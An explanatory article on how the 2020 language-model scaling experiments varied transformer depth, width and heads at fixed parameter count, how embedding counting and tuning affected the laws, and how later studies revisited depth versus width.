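# Model shape and architecture in the 2020 language model scaling results, and what they showed about algorithms

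## Loss, model size, shape and compute

Neural scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of training runs, that relate a neural network's performance to its size and to the data and computation used to train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published an influential set for language models in January 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They reported that performance depends strongly on a model's size and only weakly on its shape, meaning how its parameters (its trainable numbers) are divided among depth, width and a few other dimensions. They also found that the transformer, the design they mainly studied, beat an older design, the LSTM, mostly on words late in a long passage. Some readers concluded that algorithmic details matter little compared with scale. Whether that follows depends on what the researchers varied, what they held fixed and how they measured the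 result.

### Next-token prediction and its loss

A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The scaling experiments use the same vocabulary of 50,257 tokens as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, sets up the problem this way for GPT-2.

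The penalty for one prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is zero if that probability was 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. If a model gives the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the penalties are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Their average, 2.30 nats per token, is the cross-entropy loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.1 would have the same loss. A model that had learned nothing and gave all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats per token.

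From here on, "loss" means this average, and lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues computed it over passages of 1,024 tokens (the model's context) from text held out of training. They sometimes reported it separately at each position in the context, and the comparison with LSTMs relies on these per-token losses. Losses are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, because splitting text into tokens differently changes what the model has to predict.

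No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "my favourite colour is", even a perfect model could only give each possible next word its true probability. The loss a perfect model would still have is called irreducible, and the rest of a real model's loss is reducible. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), which fits similar laws to images and video, equates the irreducible part, under plausible assumptions, with the entropy of the data, and the reducible part with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. A percentage fall in total loss therefore understates the improvement in the reducible part. If the irreducible loss were 1.7 nats, a fall in total loss from 2.3 to 2.2 would be about 4% of the total but a sixth of the reducible loss.

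### Inside a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation. The scaling experiments used only the half that produces text. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width, and a second table adds information about the token's position. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the model's depth. Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

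A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For each token it computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with smaller vectors. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads of 64 numbers each in a model of width 512. A further matrix mixes the heads' results before they join the stream. The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It expands the vector, usually to four times the width, applies a simple nonlinear function and projects the result back down.

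Nearly all the parameters of a layer are entries in these matrices, so counting them is easy. With a width of $d$, attention needs four matrices of size $d \times d$ (for queries, keys, values and the final mixing), which makes $4d^2$ parameters. The feed-forward part needs one matrix of size $d \times 4d$ and another of size $4d \times d$, which makes $8d^2$. The whole stack therefore has

$$N \approx 12 \times n_{\text{layer}} \times d_{\text{model}}^2$$

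parameters. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, so each layer holds about 30.7 million and the stack about 1.47 billion.

$N$ leaves out the embedding tables. In the largest GPT-2, these hold (50,257 + 1,024) × 1,600, or about 82 million, parameters, which is roughly 5% of a total near 1.56 billion. Radford and colleagues reported 1,542 million, but OpenAI acknowledges in its notes to the released code that the original parameter counts were wrong. The tables make up a much larger share of small models. In one of the small models from the 2020 experiments, with 2 layers and a width of 128, $N$ is about 390,000, while the tables hold about 6.6 million parameters. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the tables because the trend with model size was much cleaner without them.

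Models with the same $N$ can have different shapes. GPT-2 has 48 layers of width 1,600, and a model with 12 layers of width 3,200 has exactly as many non-embedding parameters, because doubling the width quadruples the size of each layer. The aspect ratio, width divided by depth, is 33 for GPT-2 and 267 for the other model. The number of heads does not affect $N$ if heads get proportionally smaller as more are added. The feed-forward part can also expand by a factor other than four, which changes the coefficient of 12 in the formula for $N$, so the width or depth must change to keep $N$ the same.

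### The LSTM's fixed-size state

Before the transformer, the leading language models were recurrent networks, particularly the long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997). An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a state, which is a vector of fixed length. At every step, learned gates set how much of the old state to keep, how much of the new input to add and how much to pass on as output. Anything the network will need later has to fit into that vector, and *xLSTM* (2024), which proposes an enlarged version, attributes the LSTM's poor predictions of rare tokens to this limited storage. Information from the first token of a 1,024-token passage also has to last through about a thousand updates before it can help with the last prediction. Attention can reach that token in one step, at any distance. The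 computation attention requires grows with the square of the passage's length, while an LSTM's grows in proportion to the length. The transformer still trains faster on modern hardware because attention can process all positions in parallel, as *An overview of neural architectures for self-supervised audio representation learning* (2025) explains.

### Training compute

Training compute, $C$, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications, that training takes. To run one token through a transformer, the computer uses each parameter for about one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about $2N$. A backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice that. Hence

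$$C \approx 6 \times N \times \text{tokens}.$$

The standard training run in the 2020 experiments was 250,000 steps, each on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 131 billion tokens. Training a model the size of the largest GPT-2 this way takes roughly $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or 13 petaflop/s-days, the unit Kaplan and colleagues preferred. This estimate omits the work of comparing queries with keys, which grows with the length of the context and would add about 5% here. Apart from that term, two models with the same $N$ and different shapes take the same compute to train on the same text. Comparing shapes at fixed size is therefore close to comparing them at fixed compute, though their training times may differ.

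### The 2020 experiments and the law for model size

The training text, WebText2, came from web pages linked on Reddit whose links had a score of at least 3 from users' votes, a rough filter for quality. It contained 20.3 million documents and 22.9 billion tokens, of which the researchers set aside 660 million tokens for testing. Their models ranged from 768 non-embedding parameters, the formula's count for a single layer of width 8, to 1.5 billion. They used training sets ranging from 22 million tokens to the full dataset, and also varied shape, context length and batch size (the amount of text per training step). Most runs used the Adam optimizer and the same schedule for the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters.

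For models trained to convergence, the point at which further training hardly helps, on ample data, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}.$$

This is a power law, meaning the loss is proportional to $N$ raised to a fixed power. At 1.47 billion parameters it gives about 2.31 nats, close to the loss of the one-in-ten guesser above. Each doubling of $N$ multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or 0.95, so halving the loss would take around 9,000 times as many parameters. The corresponding exponents were 0.095 for dataset size and 0.050 for optimally allocated compute. The value of $N_c$ depends on the vocabulary, so it has no deeper meaning.

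On logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, a power law is a straight line. Taking logarithms of both sides gives $\log L = 0.076 \log N_c - 0.076 \log N$, with a slope of −0.076. The 2020 results followed such a line over six orders of magnitude in model size. It cannot continue forever, because it would eventually pass below the irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this, and from the point where two of their own trends contradict each other they made a very uncertain guess that the floor lies near 1.7 nats. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put a floor into the formula itself:

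$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $E$ the irreducible loss, and the remaining letters are constants to fit. If there is a floor, the total loss bends on logarithmic axes, and one has to subtract $E$ to get a power law's straight line back.

Hoffmann and colleagues also revised the 2020 advice on how to spend a larger compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using ten times the compute to train a model about 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the number of tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which the earlier team had not matched to the length of each run, and noted that most of the earlier models were also much smaller than theirs. In *Lecture 20* of an MIT deep learning course,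 Isola (2024) tells students to take the exact 2020 numbers "with a grain of salt". That seems right, since a routine training setting was enough to change one of the exponents.

### Exponent and offset

A better algorithm could improve a scaling curve by lowering its offset, which is how high the curve lies, or by raising its exponent, which is how fast the loss falls with scale. Let $x$ be compute, in multiples of a small starting budget, and ignore the irreducible loss.

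| Compute $x$ | Old method, $4x^{-0.05}$ | Lower offset, $3.6x^{-0.05}$ | Larger exponent, $4x^{-0.06}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 4.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 | 2.55 | 2.64 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.75 |

The lower offset reduces the loss by 10% at every budget, so on logarithmic axes its line runs parallel to the old one. To match it, the old method would need $(4/3.6)^{20}$, or about 8.2, times as much compute at any scale. The larger exponent gives no advantage at the starting budget. To match it at a thousand times that budget, the old method would need 4 times as much compute, and at a million times, 16 times as much, with the factor continuing to grow. Both improvements look modest when measured in loss and large when measured in compute because the exponents are so small.

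There was some evidence before 2020 on which kind to expect. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) fitted power laws in the amount of training data for translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition, and found that changing the architecture or optimizer shifted the curves without changing the exponent. Even if that held everywhere, a shift alone can save a great deal of compute, as the table shows.

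Depth, width and number of heads enter $L(N)$ only through $N$. Kaplan and colleagues could leave them out as separate variables because, within reasonable limits, they made little difference to the loss at a given $N$. But these are only a few of the choices that go into a language model, and nearly all the runs behind the law used the same kind of layer, optimizer and source of text. The weak effect of shape could mean that algorithms matter little, or only that a transformer of a given size does about equally well with many arrangements of its parameters.

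## How the 2020 experiments varied model shape, and what the differences cost

To test whether shape matters, Kaplan and colleagues held the number of non-embedding parameters, $N$, roughly fixed and changed one feature of the transformer at a time. They concluded that the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the size of the feed-forward layers have very weak effects on the loss. They measured these effects as percentages of the loss, and even a small percentage increase in loss can take a lot of compute to make up.

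### Changing one feature at a fixed size

The number of heads is the simplest thing to vary, because $N$ stays the same as long as the heads shrink to match. The researchers tested this on models with 25 million parameters.

A model with four times as many layers must be half as wide to keep the same number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues compared deeper, narrower models with shallower, wider ones at 50 million, 274 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They tested changes to the attention heads and the feed-forward part at one small model size each.

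The size of the feed-forward part also trades off against width. If it expands the vector by a factor $r$, a layer has $(4 + 2r) \times d_{\text{model}}^2$ parameters, where the 4 comes from attention. The coefficient is 12 at the usual $r = 4$, 20 at $r = 8$ and 6 at $r = 1$. Compared with a model at $r = 4$ with the same depth and the same $N$, a model has to be about 23% narrower at $r = 8$ and 41% wider at $r = 1$. Attention holds two thirds of a layer's parameters at $r = 1$ but only a fifth at $r = 8$. These tests used models of 50 million parameters.

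The researchers held the parameter count $N$ fixed, so when they varied depth or feed-forward size, the width changed too. Their results therefore describe trade-offs between models of the same size. Adding layers while keeping the width constant does lower the loss, because it raises $N$.

Sizes rarely match exactly, because depth and width have to be whole numbers. Kaplan and colleagues corrected for the differences by comparing each model's loss with the loss the fitted law $L(N)$ predicts for a model of that size. Three of their largest shapes show how much there was to correct. The parameter and compute figures below follow from the paper's formulas, and the last column includes the compute for comparing queries with keys and for turning the final vector into probabilities.

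| Layers | Width | Aspect ratio | $N$ | Embedding tables | Total parameters | FLOP per token, forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4,288 | 715 | 1.32 billion | 220 million | 1.54 billion | 3.13 billion |
| 48 | 1,600 | 33 | 1.47 billion | 82 million | 1.56 billion | 3.27 billion |
| 207 | 768 | 3.7 | 1.47 billion | 39 million | 1.50 billion | 3.33 billion |

The 6-layer model has 10% fewer non-embedding parameters than the 48-layer model, which has the same shape as the largest GPT-2. $L(N)$ gives 2.33 nats for the smaller count and 2.31 for the larger, a difference of 0.8%. Without a correction for parameter count, this difference would look like an effect of shape.

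### A few percent over a wide range

The loss varied by only a few percent over a wide range of model shapes. Changing the aspect ratio by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. For example, Kaplan and colleagues reported that a 6-layer model came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model, though the 6-layer model's aspect ratio was 21 times as large.

It is unclear how much of that 3% is due to shape. If it is the uncorrected difference between the two losses, the smaller $N$ accounts for 0.8 points and shape for a little over 2. If it was already corrected for $N$, shape accounts for all of it. The two models' total parameter counts are within 1% of each other, so a correction based on total parameters would be almost zero.

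Model size affected the loss much more than shape did, even when both varied by the same factor. A 40-fold increase in model size $N$ multiplies the loss by $40^{-0.076}$, or 0.76, a fall of 24%, while a 40-fold change in aspect ratio changed the loss by a few percent.

Models with fewer than two layers fell clearly off the common trend, as did models with extreme ratios of depth to width. Kaplan and colleagues give no number for "extreme", but their billion-parameter models have aspect ratios from 3.7 to 715, a 190-fold range, so the 40-fold range covers only part of what they trained. They left one-layer models out when they fitted $L(N)$ and the law for compute, though they report that including them would have changed the fits only marginally. The switch from one layer to two makes a visible lump in the plot of loss against compute. The researchers claim that shape hardly matters only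 "within reasonable limits", and they set those limits partly by seeing where the trend failed.

### Counting parameters with and without embeddings

The result also depends on how one counts parameters. When Kaplan and colleagues included the embedding tables in the count, the loss seemed to depend strongly on the number of layers as well as on size, but when they plotted the same models without the tables, models of different depths fell onto a single curve.

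When small models are compared by total parameters, depth can appear to cause differences in loss that come from the size of the embedding tables. The tables hold 51,281 numbers for every unit of width, one for each vocabulary entry and each position in the context. A model with 2 layers and a width of 180 has 10.0 million parameters in total, as does a model with 12 layers and a width of 140. The 2-layer model has 9.2 million parameters in its tables and 0.78 million in its layers. The 12-layer model has 7.2 million in its tables and 2.8 million in its layers, which is 3.6 times as many layer parameters. $L(N)$ has no term for depth, but because $N$ excludes the tables, it predicts a loss about 10% higher for the 2-layer model. In billion-parameter models, the tables are a small share of the total, so the two ways of counting nearly agree.

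Leaving the embedding tables out of the parameter count is reasonable if the question is how depth affects the layers themselves. But shape matters a good deal for a small model with a fixed total number of parameters, because it determines how many of them go into the tables.

The tables also add compute that $6N$ per token leaves out. Looking up a token's vector at the start takes almost no compute, but at the end the model has to compare its final vector with every entry in the vocabulary, which takes about $2 \times 50{,}257 \times d_{\text{model}}$ operations per token. The 2020 models reused the embedding table for this step, so it added no parameters, and Kaplan and colleagues left its compute out along with the table. For their model with 2 layers and a width of 128, the layers' own parameters account for about 0.8 million operations per token and the final step for 12.9 million.

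This omission distorted another of the paper's laws, which describes how the best model size grows with the compute budget $C$. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best size grows as $C^{0.73}$, and Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, later revised this to about $C^{0.50}$.

The method of counting explains much of the gap, according to Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. Their argument starts from a model that keeps its aspect ratio as it grows. Depth then rises in step with width, so the layers' parameters grow as the cube of the width, while the tables grow only in proportion to it. The total is therefore

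$$N_{\text{total}} = N + \omega N^{1/3},$$

where $\omega$ depends on the vocabulary and the aspect ratio. Fitting this form to the models that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained gave $\omega = 47{,}491$ and implied an aspect ratio of about 39, close to the 40 that Pearce and Song had judged sensible from the 2020 plots. With that $\omega$ the tables and the layers are equally large at about 10 million non-embedding parameters. The 2020 vocabulary was bigger, and the same formula with an aspect ratio of 40 puts the crossover near 21 million. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the 2020 range of model sizes lies below that point.

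In very small models, where the embedding tables dominate, the total grows only as the cube root of $N$, so a modest rise in the best total size corresponds to a much steeper rise in the best $N$. Pearce and Song put their formula into the loss law of Hoffmann and colleagues and, with one set of fitted constants, found an exponent of 0.76 for very small models and 0.51 for very large ones. They then simulated training curves for 20 models covering the 2020 range of sizes and fitted a single power law to the result, as the 2020 team had done with real runs. This gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the constants. As a check, they trained five tiny models, of 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters, and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

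Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reached a similar answer with over 900 training runs at roughly the compute scale of the 2020 work. They tried to reproduce the 2020 exponent of 0.88, the value before correction for batch size, and got 0.86 on one dataset and 0.84 on another. Counting the last layer's compute lowered both to about 0.70. That layer's share of compute ranged from roughly 10% in their largest models to 90% in their smallest. Shortening the warmup, the initial period when the learning rate rises to its full value, lowered the exponent to 0.60. Setting the batch size, the learning rate and one of the optimizer's constants separately for each model size lowered it to between 0.50 and 0.52.

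Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed matching the learning rate decay to the length of each run, but doing so moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The two 2024 studies differ slightly in how much they attribute to each cause. Pearce and Song did not find the warmup problem themselves but cite Porian and colleagues, whose experiments used about a thousand times as much compute. In both studies, the largest single effect came from what the 2020 team left out of its count.

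The shape comparisons mostly avoid this problem, because the error arises mainly between models of very different sizes and each comparison stayed at one size. But at smaller sizes, a comparison at equal $N$ still gives wide models extra compute that the count leaves out. For example, a hypothetical model with 3 layers of width 1,180 needs about a third more compute per token, with the final step included, than one with 14 layers of width 544, though both have 50 million non-embedding parameters. The billion-parameter shapes in the table differ by only about 6% in compute per token, because the extra compute in a wide model's final step roughly offsets what it saves on attention.

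### Converting a loss difference into compute

A note on the 2020 chart of shapes puts a price on the differences: 22% more compute makes up for a 1% higher loss. It follows from the law for optimally allocated compute, $L \propto C^{-0.05}$. Suppose a poorly shaped model has a loss higher than the best shape's by a fraction $\delta$. To close the gap, its builders must multiply their compute by a factor $k$ that satisfies

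$$k^{-0.05} = \frac{1}{1+\delta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = (1+\delta)^{1/0.05} = (1+\delta)^{20}.$$

Making up a 1% difference in loss takes $1.01^{20}$, or 1.22, times as much compute, which is the figure in the note. A 3% difference takes 1.81 times as much, and a 10% difference takes 6.7 times as much. On the same hardware, a team that chose a shape with a 3% higher loss would need 18 days to reach a loss that the better shape reaches in 10.

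The law used for this conversion has no term for irreducible loss, but extra compute can reduce only the loss above that floor. Pearce and Song give two versions of the compute law that subtract a floor, both derived from the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues. One has a floor of 1.69 nats and an exponent of 0.155, and the other has a floor of 1.82 nats and an exponent of 0.178. If the better shape has a loss of 2.31 nats, the value of $L(N)$ for the largest GPT-2, the factors are as follows.

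| Loss higher by | No floor, exponent 0.050 | Floor 1.69, exponent 0.155 | Floor 1.82, exponent 0.178 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.22 | 1.27 | 1.29 |
| 3% | 1.81 | 1.99 | 2.09 |
| 10% | 6.7 | 7.8 | 8.7 |

With the lower floor, the better shape in the 3% case has 0.62 nats of reducible loss. The worse shape has 0.07 nats more, or 11%, so it needs about $1.11^{1/0.155} \approx 2$ times the compute to match the better one. Subtracting the floor makes the gap a larger share of the reducible loss, but the larger exponent means each percent takes less compute to remove. At a loss of 2.31 nats, the two changes nearly cancel.

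They do not cancel everywhere. For a model of 50 million parameters, with a loss near 3 nats, making up the same 3% takes only about 1.5 times the compute. At a loss of 2.0, it would take between 3 and 5 times the compute. If there is a floor, making up a fixed percentage of the total loss takes a larger multiple of compute as models improve. The floors come from different training text and a different vocabulary, so they are only a rough guide to the 2020 models, although Kaplan and colleagues made a similar guess of 1.7.

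Other reasonable ways to convert loss into compute give somewhat lower figures. The shape experiments trained every model for the same number of steps, nearly to convergence, and under those conditions lowering the loss requires a larger model. By $L(N)$, making up 3% takes $1.03^{1/0.076}$, or 1.48, times as many parameters and therefore about 1.48 times the compute. Pearce and Song also simulated fitting the compute law by the 2020 method and got exponents of 0.066 and 0.069, a little steeper than the published ones. With those exponents, making up 3% takes between 1.5 and 1.6 times the compute. So offsetting a 3% penalty at the scale of GPT-2 takes somewhere between 1.5 and 2 times the compute.

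A factor of two in compute is small in a study that varied model size about two-million-fold, but it is not small for a team paying for a large training run. The 2020 chart supports both judgements, since the researchers printed the conversion from loss to compute on it. A reader who remembers only that the loss changed by "a few percent" will miss how much the difference matters to that team.

### Training close to convergence

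The experimental conditions limit how far the result extends. Each standard run covered about 131 billion tokens from a training text of about 22 billion, so a model went through the text nearly six times. Kaplan and colleagues compared shapes at the end of these runs, when further training hardly helped.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" itself recommends against training close to convergence. It calculates that a team with a fixed compute budget should train a larger model and stop when its loss is still about 10% above the converged value. Compared with training to within 2% of convergence, this reaches the same loss with 2.7 times as many parameters, 7.7 times fewer steps and 65% less compute. Comparing final losses doesn't show whether a deep or a wide model reaches that earlier stopping point faster.

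Kaplan and colleagues also tried a variety of learning-rate schedules on a model of 3 million parameters, with the rate falling along a cosine curve, along a straight line, or faster or slower than either. The differences between schedules looked like statistical noise. They judged the choice mostly irrelevant, provided that the learning rates summed over training were large enough and that the schedule had a warmup and a final decay to nearly zero. They acknowledged that they had not tried higher learning rates in runs that stopped short of convergence. Later work did check the shorter runs.

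The learning rate schedule mattered in compute-limited training. The standard warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, and Porian and colleagues found that the smaller models reached their compute-optimal point before it ended. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats per token at small budgets, but helped little at larger ones. Fitting the decay to the length of the run also lowered the loss substantially, but its benefit grew with compute. Half a nat is far more than any reported difference between reasonable shapes. These results don't prove that shape has a hidden effect in short runs, but they do mean that a weak effect near convergence is poor evidence for a weak effect earlier.

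The dataset was slightly too small for the largest models. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model needs about $5{,}000 \times N^{0.74}$ training tokens to keep the effect of overfitting (learning the training text too closely) below 0.02 nats. For the GPT-2 shape that is about 30 billion tokens, more than the dataset held. They expected only mild overfitting. It would distort the comparison among billion-parameter shapes only if some shapes overfit more than others.

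### Learning rates and noise

Most of the runs took their learning rate from a rule of thumb that depends on $N$ alone:

$$\text{learning rate} \approx 0.003239 - 0.0001395 \ln N.$$

The rule gives larger models smaller learning rates because they are more likely to become unstable in training. The rate is about 0.0008 at 50 million parameters and 0.0003 at 1.5 billion. The rule gives nearly the same rate to a model of width 4,288 and one of width 768. Kaplan and colleagues suspected that the best rate also depends on width, and they expected someone could improve the rule. They listed the scale of the initial parameter values and the optimizer's momentum among other settings they might have neglected to tune.

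If the learning rate rule suited ordinary shapes better than unusual ones, part of the 6-layer model's 3% higher loss comes from a poor learning rate. Tuning the rate for each shape would then make shape look even less important. But it could also change the best aspect ratio, or lower the loss of some shapes more than others inside the flat region. The experiments cannot separate these possibilities.

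Chance differences between runs also limit how small an effect the experiments can detect. The paper estimates this variation at roughly 0.02 nats between random seeds and 0.05 between runs in the schedule experiments. Kaplan and colleagues advised averaging several runs to confirm any change smaller than 0.05. They also found that the variation was roughly constant across model sizes, so it is a larger percentage of the loss in better models. At a loss of 2.31 nats, 0.02 is 0.9% and 0.05 is 2.2%. With a compute exponent of 0.05, making up these differences would take 19% and 53% more compute.

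Comparing two shapes with one run each could therefore miss a difference equivalent to a fifth of the training budget, and perhaps half of it. The 3% gap between the 6-layer and 48-layer models is about 0.07 nats, which is larger than both estimates of the noise but not much larger than the higher one. The experiments are good evidence that no reasonable shape is disastrous, but much weaker evidence that two reasonable shapes perform equally well.

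### Equal parameters, unequal running time

Holding $N$ fixed is one way to compare models fairly, but holding something else fixed can change the result. Kaplan and colleagues found this with recurrent transformers, which apply the same parameters several times. These did slightly better than standard transformers with the same number of parameters, but slightly worse than standard transformers with the same compute, because each reuse of a parameter requires another multiplication.

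Standard transformers of equal $N$ need similar compute, but they may take different amounts of time to run. A computer has to work through 207 layers one after another, while it can do much of the work inside each of 6 very wide layers in parallel. Kaplan and colleagues noted that wide networks are easier to spread over many processors. Engineers can assign a deep network's layers to different devices, but this eventually requires larger batches as the number of devices grows. Because shape has only a weak effect on loss, engineers have some freedom to choose a shape that suits their hardware. The time they save depends on the machine and can't be determined from the loss curves.

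### Other text, and tasks

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether models with different shapes but the same loss on WebText2 would differ on other text. They evaluated models of about 1.5 billion parameters and various depths on other collections, including books and Wikipedia. A model's loss on these collections followed from its loss on WebText2, with no visible effect of depth. However, the 12-layer model overfit on a collection of books from the internet, so the team reported its loss from an earlier point in training. They called the overfitting surprising and had not seen it in any other experiment.

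This check makes it less likely that the flat results were peculiar to one dataset, but it still measured only next-token loss. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would bring better performance on language tasks, and they warned that smooth changes in loss could hide qualitative changes in what a model can do. A 6-layer and a 48-layer model with losses within 3% of each other could therefore differ by more than 3% at answering questions or following an argument, and either model could be the better one.

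## Later tests of depth and width, and explanations of the result

The 2020 team compared shapes at the end of long training runs, set learning rates without regard to depth, and measured only the loss on text. Later researchers changed each of these conditions. Most found that shape matters somewhat more than the 2020 results suggest, though they disagree about whether models should be deeper or wider. They disagree partly because some measured the loss in pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), while others measured success at tasks that need many steps of reasoning, or running time.

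These studies mostly describe shape by its aspect ratio. The same ratio means very different numbers of layers at different sizes, as these approximate shapes show:

| Aspect ratio | 50 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 layers of width 275 | 171 layers of width 855 |
| 10 | 35 layers of width 347 | 108 layers of width 1,077 |
| 60 | 10 or 11 layers of width 630 | 33 layers of width 1,957 |
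| 100 | 7 or 8 layers of width 747 | 23 layers of width 2,321 |
| 300 | 3 or 4 layers of width 1,077 | 11 layers of width 3,347 |

### Pretraining loss when the tuning suits the depth

The best aspect ratio for text in the 2020 experiments was about 100, and many later language models kept to it. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argue that the 2020 comparison was unfair to deep models. A deeper model adds more outputs to the residual stream, so a learning rate that works for 2 layers may be wrong for 100. Searching for good settings at full size takes a lot of compute, so engineers prefer to tune a small model and carry the settings over to the large one. A set of rules called the maximal update parameterization, or μP, lets them do this when the model gets wider, but it does not work reliably when the model gets deeper.

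The remedy is to shrink each block's contribution as the number of layers, $L$, grows:

$$h^{\ell+1} = h^{\ell} + L^{-\alpha} F_\ell(h^\ell).$$

Here $h^\ell$ is the residual stream entering block $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the attention or feed-forward computation in that block. If the blocks' outputs were independent random vectors, their sum would grow as $\sqrt{L}$, and $\alpha = 0.5$ would keep it steady. If they pointed in similar directions, the sum would grow as $L$, and keeping it steady would require $\alpha = 1$. Dey and colleagues measure depth relative to a base model of 2 layers. At 179 layers, $\alpha = 1$ therefore multiplies each block's output by 2/179, or 0.011, while $\alpha = 0.5$ multiplies it by 0.11. CompleteP is their name for the version with $\alpha = 1$ and matching adjustments to the optimizer and other settings.

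They first trained models of 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens each. CompleteP was the only rule that kept the best learning rate and the best scale for the initial parameters the same at every depth. It was also the only rule under which deeper models consistently reached a lower loss without new tuning.

"Don't be lazy: CompleteP enables compute-efficient deep transformers" retested the effect of shape using models of 50 million, 300 million and 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had used. Each model was trained on only 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the amount Hoffmann and colleagues had found compute-optimal. The best aspect ratio rose with model size but stayed below about 60. With CompleteP, even models with a ratio near 10 were almost as efficient as those with the best ratio, so at 1.5 billion parameters a model with more than 100 layers does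 nearly as well as one with about 33.

Dey and colleagues also estimated that, at the largest model size, CompleteP uses 11.8% less compute than μP for the best shape and 34.4% less for a 179-layer model, whose aspect ratio is below 5. At least part of the apparent inefficiency of very deep models therefore comes from poor tuning.

The drop in the best ratio from 100 to below 60 is harder to attribute, because the 2025 models also trained on a different mixture of text, for a shorter time, and with a different position encoding. Tuning also mattered less in these runs than in the 300-million-token ones. CompleteP does clearly make models at the deep end of the range competitive, where they had looked wasteful before.

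### Conflicting results on depth at a fixed compute budget

In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) trained 22 models, called the Gemstones, to separate the effects of width and depth. The models have 50 million to 2 billion parameters, 3 to 80 layers and widths from 256 to 3,072. Each was trained on 350 billion tokens, which is about 175 per parameter even for the largest. At a given number of FLOP, the deeper models reached a lower loss. The team also measured the loss of the models with 500 million or more parameters on four collections of web text. The losses differed between collections, but the models ranked in the same order on each, and the deeper ones consistently did better.

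Some of that advantage may come from the final output step, which takes more compute in wider models. With the Gemstones' vocabulary of 50,304 entries, it takes about 258 million operations per token at a width of 2,560 and 129 million at a width of 1,280. For the same total compute, a narrower model therefore has more left for its layers. This helps at the size of these models, but the difference is a smaller share of total compute in larger ones, so it is a poor reason to expect the same advantage at a hundred billion parameters.

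The Gemstones team divided the learning rate by the width times the square root of the depth. Dey and colleagues object that such a rule leaves deep models unstable and badly tuned, and say this led the team to favour shallow models. However, the version of the Gemstones paper in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings reports that deep models perform better per FLOP. If the objection is right, better tuning would only increase their lead. Some of the widest models also had sudden jumps in loss, and the team had to return to earlier checkpoints and adjust the learning rate for the most extreme shapes.

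Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, reach the opposite conclusion. They trained models of 30 shapes, with 17 million to 7 billion parameters, and fitted laws in which the best depth grows as $C^{0.12}$ and the best width as $C^{0.34}$. They also describe a critical depth, proportional to the width raised to the power 0.44, beyond which extra layers increase the loss even though they add parameters. In their main example, a 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters has a loss 0.12 nats higher than a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion.

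The difference in size does not explain this gap, because it accounts for only about 0.01 nats under the 2020 law $L(N)$. If the parameter counts follow the usual formula, the two models have aspect ratios of roughly 45 and 130, both well within the range where Kaplan and colleagues had found the loss to be flat. Yet the gap is larger than the roughly 0.07 nats that separated their 6-layer and 48-layer models.

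There is good reason to suspect that the deep models were poorly trained. An extra layer in a residual network can output zero, which leaves the residual stream unchanged, so a deeper model can represent everything a shallower one of the same width can. If the deeper model's loss is higher, either it has overfit or training has failed to find parameters that would have done at least as well. Dey and colleagues observed this training failure when they added layers without adjusting the other settings. The 0.12 nats is therefore evidence against depth itself only if the 64-layer model had settings that suited 64 layers.

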